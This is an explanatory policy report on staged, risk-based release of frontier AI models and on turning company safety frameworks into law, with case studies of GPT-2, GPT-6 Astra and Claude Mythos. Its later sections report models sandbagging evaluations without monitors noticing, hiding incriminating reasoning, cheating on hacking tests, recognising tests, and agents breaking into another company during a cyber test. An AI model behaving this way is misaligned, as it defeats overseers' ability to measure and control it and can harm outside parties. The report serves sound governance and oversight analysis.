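# Turning AI developers' staged, risk-based release practices into law

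## What staged, risk-based release is and how it could become law

In staged, risk-based release, a developer first tests a new artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities, then uses the results to decide how soon to release it and to whom. A model that shows little danger is released with little delay. If a model might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, the developer gives it to a few selected testers first or delays release until it has added safeguards. Some large companies already work roughly like this. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

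The practice could become law fairly simply. A company follows it and proposes it to the rest of its industry, and rivals adopt it. Later a legislature makes it binding, but only on the makers of the most capable models. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes this order in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where review is voluntary at first and passing it becomes compulsory later.

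One argument for starting with soft rules is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because a government may lock in useless rules if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits for proof. But a company can drop a voluntary rule as soon as it becomes expensive. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from courtroom risk scores to a model borrowed from nuclear inspection. The leading developers' voluntary promises, which are what govern the most capable systems today, had the weakest institutional design of the six.

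### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, but exact definitions differ. In 2023 the White House and seven companies agreed on commitments that covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a model that only equalled OpenAI's GPT-4 was excluded. A year later, at a summit in Seoul, companies accepted a wider definition that also includes models that match the most advanced ones.

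Lawmakers want a threshold they can apply before anyone has tested a model, and many use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, since models trained with more of it are usually, but not always, more capable.

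Staged release means giving access to an AI model in steps, with a decision before each one. The steps can be larger versions of the model, wider circles of users, or a move from a hosted service to files that anyone can download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the time between steps as the purpose of staged release, since developers can use it to watch for abuse and study possible harms. There is no standard length for this interval, and serious research on social effects takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

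A risk tier is a category of models, defined by a developer or a law, based on the harm they could help cause. Each tier has set precautions. Developers write their tiers into a safety framework, a document that states which dangers they test for, which results trigger precautions and who decides on release. These frameworks mostly consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model has a certain capability.

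A model can pose risks before its public release, or without one, because a company can use it internally for months to write code or train other models. In its first safety framework, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, distinguished "deployment risks" from "containment risks". Deployment risks come from active use of a model, including misuse by the company's own staff. Containment risks come from merely possessing a model, since a thief could steal it or it could escape during internal use. A rule that applies only at public release misses most containment risks.

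Most of these texts address catastrophic risk, which also has no fixed threshold. Anthropic used the term for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The law covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's earlier policy.

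Self-regulation means rules that companies set for themselves, alone or together, and have no legal duty to follow. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Formalisation is the process of turning self-regulation into statute, and it can stop at several points before a statute is passed.

### Five degrees of obligation

1. An unwritten practice: in 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as what it called an experiment.
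2. A published company policy: in 2023 Anthropic announced the tests and safeguards it would require of its own future models.
3. A shared voluntary standard: in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them, signed a common pledge to assess models before making them public.
4. A legal duty to publish and follow one's own policy: since January 2026 large frontier developers have owed this duty under California's SB 53.
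5. A legal duty to pass an outside standard before release: since 2023 providers of public-facing generative AI in China that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment first.

The Chinese and Californian examples come from Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

Who can act when a company breaks the rule and who writes the rule both change along this list, but not together. SB 53 changes who can act but leaves the writing almost entirely with the company. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but according to the Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standard for what they write. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability that somebody can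 monitor and enforce. Companies stop writing their own rules only when the law requires them to meet an outside standard.

Europe does not fit neatly into any of the five, because the AI Act puts binding duties on the makers of models with systemic risk, while the Code of Practice that details those duties is voluntary. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies, but other companies must do so by some other means, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

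A stronger obligation also does not guarantee more protection against the worst outcomes. To pass the Chinese assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a better-tested outside standard to medical devices, and had authorised over 1,250 AI-enabled ones by early 2025. Rost notes that most are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess, and that none is generative AI. The method may not carry over to a general-purpose model, which can do thousands of things its reviewers never thought to test.

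### GPT-2, the first staged release

GPT-2 was a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one instead. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes these concerns as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

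OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the largest version to 5 November. The plan was partly improvised. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the label "staged release" only in May, after opinion had split between people who saw a smart precaution and people who saw a publicity stunt.

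The pauses did produce evidence. OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger versions, some of them under a legal agreement. People surveyed by Cornell University rated the credibility of the output at 6.07 out of ten for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave that small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI still released the largest model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

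That may well have been the right call, but OpenAI didn't reach it by following a rule. Three months earlier, OpenAI had warned in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* only that a partner's findings or abuse of the August model could change its plan, and it gave no figure for either. It also had little control over what other developers did. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could rebuild the model whether or not OpenAI published it. One developer's delay helps only while the others are behind or willing to wait, which is a large part of the argument for an industry-wide rule.

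A second weakness was that OpenAI chose its own examiners. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly because outside auditors may fear losing that access if they publish something unflattering.

### The written promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first joint promise on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For every major release of a new model in its scope, the companies would have people inside and outside the firm attack the model to find its dangers, and would publish a report on what it could and could not do. They also promised to

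- share information about risks with each other and with governments,
- protect unreleased model weights, the files of learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model,
- reward outsiders who report flaws,
- develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images,
- do research on social risks such as bias, and
- put AI to work on problems like cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. But the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

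Anthropic supplied the missing rule two months later with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous knowledge but is too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine does. Level 2 requires fairly light precautions: a published description of the model, rules on acceptable use, and training to refuse harmful requests. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if testing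 by expert attackers showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and to pause training or release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

Anthropic compared this to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, and hoped other laboratories would adopt the policy too.

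Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. In cybersecurity, a model would score medium if it made skilled attackers markedly faster, and high if it could find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with no human help. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. These limits applied to scores taken after adding safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards lowered its score enough. The limits therefore depend heavily on how well OpenAI measures its own safeguards.

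The approach spread well beyond its inventors in May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution could keep its risks below those thresholds. This commitment is far stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate".

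All of these promises were voluntary, and some who welcomed the Seoul text already saw it as a preliminary step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the developer xAI, thought it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Company practice was also converging. For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the evaluation organisation METR compared the published frameworks in August 2024 and found capability thresholds, tests for them and matching security measures in every one. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

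### Capability, use and openness

People who argue about release rules tend to confuse the danger of a model's capability, which is what it could do in anybody's hands, with the danger of using it for a particular job. COMPAS is a statistical tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is not a frontier model, and a study that Rost cites found it barely better at this than untrained volunteers. Yet the news organisation ProPublica found that it falsely marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and that harm comes from using it in sentencing. The AI Act treats the two dangers separately, with one set of rules for models of great size and capability and another for "high-risk" settings. Staged release belongs with the first, although the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by the setting of use.

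Developers choose separately whether to publish a model's weights (an open release) or keep them and sell access (a closed release). OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and eventually published everything. Meta signed the Seoul commitments just after launching Llama 3, which it promotes as open source. Hassabis would apply his test to frontier models and exempt weaker ones, whether open or closed.

Publishing a model's weights limits what a staged release can achieve, because nobody can recall them. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to finish testing first, while one who keeps them secret can still restrict access or add a safeguard after discovering a mistake. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

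## How developers sort models by risk and decide on release

A developer that keeps its weights secret can choose who gets a new model, when they get it and which requests it will refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their procedure for making these choices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version.

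All three follow roughly the same order. The company chooses which dangers to look for and sets a threshold for each. It tests the model, adds safeguards and writes down why the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody senior then decides whether to release the model and, if so, the company releases it in stages and watches what happens. The details differ a good deal, including what counts as a danger.

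### Choosing the dangers and setting the thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to causing harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to undo. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

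OpenAI's main list of dangers included persuasion in 2023, but the company has since removed it and now deals with it in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning. It has moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of dangers, which it studies without setting thresholds. Requiring dangers on the main list to be measurable makes sense for a testing programme, but it means a serious danger can be left off because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

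Anthropic has four thresholds:

- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that lets a well-funded team develop new weapons of this kind, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the few specialists who could do it today;
- a model that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive systems, which could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
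- a model that automates research, above all AI research, or dramatically speeds it up.

This framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they are the reason for the highest risk rating OpenAI has given any model. A law that only required each company to follow its own framework would therefore require the two companies to look for different risks.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each risk area, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would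 meet a Critical standard.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added earlier thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, the new levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. This should make it harder for a model to go from no special treatment to the strictest treatment in one step.

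Some thresholds are very hard to define precisely. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times better, for a ninefold gain overall. The threshold would then require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

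Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI tools are speeding up research a great deal but the overall pace of progress stays constant because other sources of progress are declining. The company's reason is that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. But it revised the definition just as its models were getting close to the threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

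The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ between companies. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause. Its plans for the research threshold now include logging all critical AI development work and pursuing ambitious security projects. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat its safety roadmap goals as hard commitments.

### Tests, safeguards and the written argument

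A capability test is supposed to find the most a model can do, so testers have to elicit its best performance, a process called elicitation. METR compared twelve company policies and found a commitment to elicitation in only seven. OpenAI promises in its framework to test the full extent of a model's abilities, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that the framework does not describe the tests in detail.

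Anthropic's first policy relied on tests fixed in advance. The company dropped that approach in October 2024, arguing that its most accurate tests changed too often and that fixed ones might miss new risks. Both points are fair, but an outsider can check whether a model passed a named test much more easily than whether a company was right to be satisfied with evidence it selected itself.

If the tests show danger, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. Anthropic's main protection against weapons misuse is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In its plans for these safeguards, Anthropic described using a model that takes little compute to scan conversations, and a stronger one to check anything that looks suspicious. Some trusted customers get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways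 of wording requests to get around a model's restrictions.

By October 2026 Anthropic had built an automated system to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares that system with the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September. The target was for the system to match or beat the bounty hunters' combined findings, and Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October, almost three months early. This is encouraging, but Anthropic set the target and judged the result.

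Developers next write an argument, often called a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one example. It makes eight main claims to argue that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Among these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the bad tendencies Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe tendencies it doesn't know about are very unlikely. Others are that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if these judgements were wrong. The report then lists weak points in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

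The argument can accept some risk. Anthropic's policy calls for an estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards and an explanation of why the benefits justify it. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Neither standard defines how much risk is too much, so the decision depends heavily on who makes it.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the risk assessment and on any development or release that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

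At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Accounts differ on who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the company's preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

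Google DeepMind's procedure is less clear. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, says that a designated internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. Under all three procedures, then, a company can normally release a dangerous model without outside approval.

The companies now make some of these decisions well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape, to test whether the barriers hold. That month Anthropic acted at an even earlier stage, postponing the start of training for its next model from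 November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its work on security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview, and one model under two names

Early access has grown from a small experiment into something closer to a limited product launch. OpenAI let only four research organisations try the larger versions of GPT-2. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026, and about 200 had it by June.

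Expanding early access to more organisations gives the developer more evidence about how a model behaves in real work, and gives those organisations time to use it before everyone else can. It provides less evidence about misuse, because selected partners have little reason to attack anyone with the model or spend weeks trying to break its safeguards, and the developer has kept out the people who would. A few months without incident among 200 organisations is therefore weak evidence that a release to millions of people would be safe.

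Anthropic also sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with safeguards set for each product. The same abilities can be acceptable for one group of customers and too dangerous for another, much as Anthropic's policy lets trusted users bypass some classifiers. This is a sensible way to avoid denying everyone a useful tool because a few people might misuse it. But a thief who copied the weights of either product would get the same underlying model, so the company has to guard both to the standard of the riskier one. The company's own sorting isn't final either, since the US government suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026.

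### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of what a company does when a model reaches its top risk tier. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, the top tier, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

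OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for Astra's final rating of Critical, which OpenAI reached on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then directed it at a well-protected browser, and it produced an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

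Under its framework, OpenAI was to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but the 2025 text did not define that standard. OpenAI defined much of it as it went along. *Path to Astra* says the safeguards must stop malicious users and also catch the model if it takes harmful actions on its own. The company had already paused some training for two weeks because its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test in July. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

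So OpenAI took about a month to write the standard and decide that it had met it. Perhaps nobody else could have done this as quickly, but if a developer can end a halt by approving its own new safeguards, the rule limits the developer only as much as the developer chooses.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It made the model broadly available but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. More organisations gained access to Mythos Preview over time, whereas most Astra users got the model almost at once and only its most dangerous use was released in stages. This kind of staging has little effect on ordinary customers, but it depends on safeguards that can reliably distinguish the dangerous use from other uses.

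OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for the classifiers and other layers to catch. OpenAI also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop the task if something looks unauthorised. The company warned that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

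OpenAI released Astra, but by November it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### The low-risk route

Most models don't get this treatment. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, the report on a model's safety tests that usually accompanies a major release. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

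Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a new public model gets its own risk analysis only if Anthropic decides that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Any other model is covered in the next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's public models together. Anthropic may still test such a model and publish a system card for it, but it does not make a separate argument that the model is safe enough.

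Exempting minor updates from the full procedure makes sense because few people have the skills to test models, and fully testing every update would leave them less time for the dangerous models. Anthropic found in 2024 that its schedule of full assessments every three months had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and it extended the interval to six months.

Developers have to decide that a model is low-risk before doing the tests that would show it. They rely on simpler indicators, such as how much computing power the model used or how it does on general benchmarks. These indicators are usually right, but they can miss a model of middling general ability that is very good at one dangerous thing. When a developer publishes no results, as with GPT-4.1, outsiders cannot check whether it was right to classify the model as low-risk.

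A law could keep the low-risk route but also require developers to publish a short statement of which earlier model the new one resembles and which quick tests they ran to confirm the resemblance. This would take far less work than a full risk report.

### How sorting goes wrong

The simplest error is a test that misses an ability the model has. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. By February 2026 it had a harder problem, because its models were so close to the threshold for automated research that ruling out that they had crossed it required more subjective judgement than the company wanted.

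METR later agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But unlike the company, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had probably not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall rate of progress. Even so, a law that imposed duties "when a model crosses the threshold" would be hard to apply to this threshold.

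A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It can look less capable than it is if it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a way around sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

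That makes one of Astra's best results harder to interpret. OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, and a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work supports this, with Astra receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that recognised the test would also score zero. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep sabotage risks low, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

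Safeguards can fail after release even when the original rating was right. Attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks, and a company may discover that a safeguard was never running where it was needed. A rating that assumes certain safeguards is valid only where they are running. OpenAI believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the agents that carried it out were in an internal test. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not find out until a week later.

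The developer often gains from a low risk rating, because a high one can mean months of extra work and a slower launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. The developer also controls most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted from the published version most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

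Few industries would let a manufacturer choose the test for its own product, run it, grade it and keep the results, as AI developers do. This doesn't prove that the companies cheat. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating and accepted delays as a result, and Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold. A high rating can also work as advertising, because customers may take it as a sign that the product is powerful.

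### An invented example: how strict should the test be?

Even an honest developer has to choose between the risk of clearing a high-risk model and the risk of delaying a low-risk one. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry produces 20 models a year, 4 of them high-risk, and can sort them with either of two tests. Each model that fails the test waits 30 days for further review.

| Invented figures, per year | Looser test | Stricter test |
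|---|---|---|
| Share of high-risk models caught | 90% | 98% |
| Share of harmless models cleared | 85% | 60% |
| High-risk models missed | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Harmless models delayed | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Days of needless delay | 72 | 192 |

The looser test misses 10% of the 4 high-risk models each year, or one every two and a half years, and delays 15% of the 16 harmless ones. The stricter test misses only about one high-risk model every twelve and a half years, but it delays 40% of the harmless ones.

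Moving to the stricter test therefore prevents 0.32 misses a year and adds 120 days of needless delay, or 375 days for each extra dangerous model caught. The stricter test is worth it if missing a dangerous model would do more harm than 375 days of delay spread over several harmless products. This looks like an easy choice for a model that could help start a pandemic, but not for one that might produce somewhat better phishing emails.

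The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 of the 20 were high-risk, the stricter test would cause almost 1,800 days of delay for each extra high-risk model it caught, because it would mostly delay harmless products. Faster reviews would reduce the delay. If each review took 10 days, the original figure of 375 days would fall to 125. So a regulator that wants strict tests should also want enough reviewers to do the follow-up quickly.

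An open release is another reason to choose the stricter test, because the developer can't recall the weights if it later finds something that testing missed.

The precise percentages are the least realistic part of the example. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models the current tests catch, because that would require knowing which of the cleared models were actually dangerous. The developer has to guess, knowing that it will bear most of the losses from a delay, while other people will bear most of the harm if the tests miss a dangerous model.

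## Whether developers keep their own release rules

A developer that bears most of the losses from a delay has a reason to bend its own rules when following them becomes expensive. Researchers have tried to measure how often companies do this, mostly by reading what the companies publish. On that evidence, the leading developers keep many of their promises. But the promises are often vague, and several companies have weakened the ones that would cost them most.

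### What the scorecards found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find dangers. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

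The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, because the remaining five companies got at most two points out of three, which caps the average at 20.8%. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every type of danger the White House named.

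A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. Some high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but about half of them make no models that produce either.

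Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74.4% on their White House commitments, against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership may help companies keep their promises, or companies that already worked this way may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what any company would have done without the commitments. They also couldn't test whether companies hold back dangerous models, because the commitments didn't include doing so.

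In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI looked at how much companies promise in the first place. They rated twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise far more without inventing anything new.

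Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, which explains some of the low scores. But they also found wording that makes compliance almost impossible to check. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, a rule it can hardly break. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

These ratings cover the frameworks' contents, and a company with a strong framework might ignore it. The researchers also noted that six other companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not done so. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's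 thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

The newest comparable scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, in winter 2025, and only Meta's rose.

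This index is the broadest of the three scorecards and the least exact. It covers matters that have little to do with release, such as military work, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's objection that the method doesn't suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify.

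| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises shown to be kept | Stelling and colleagues: strength of safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | not scored | 16% | F |

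Google could show that it had kept about three-quarters of its promises to the White House, but its own framework received only a fifth of the available marks. A company that has promised little can still score very well on compliance.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind the models. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing.

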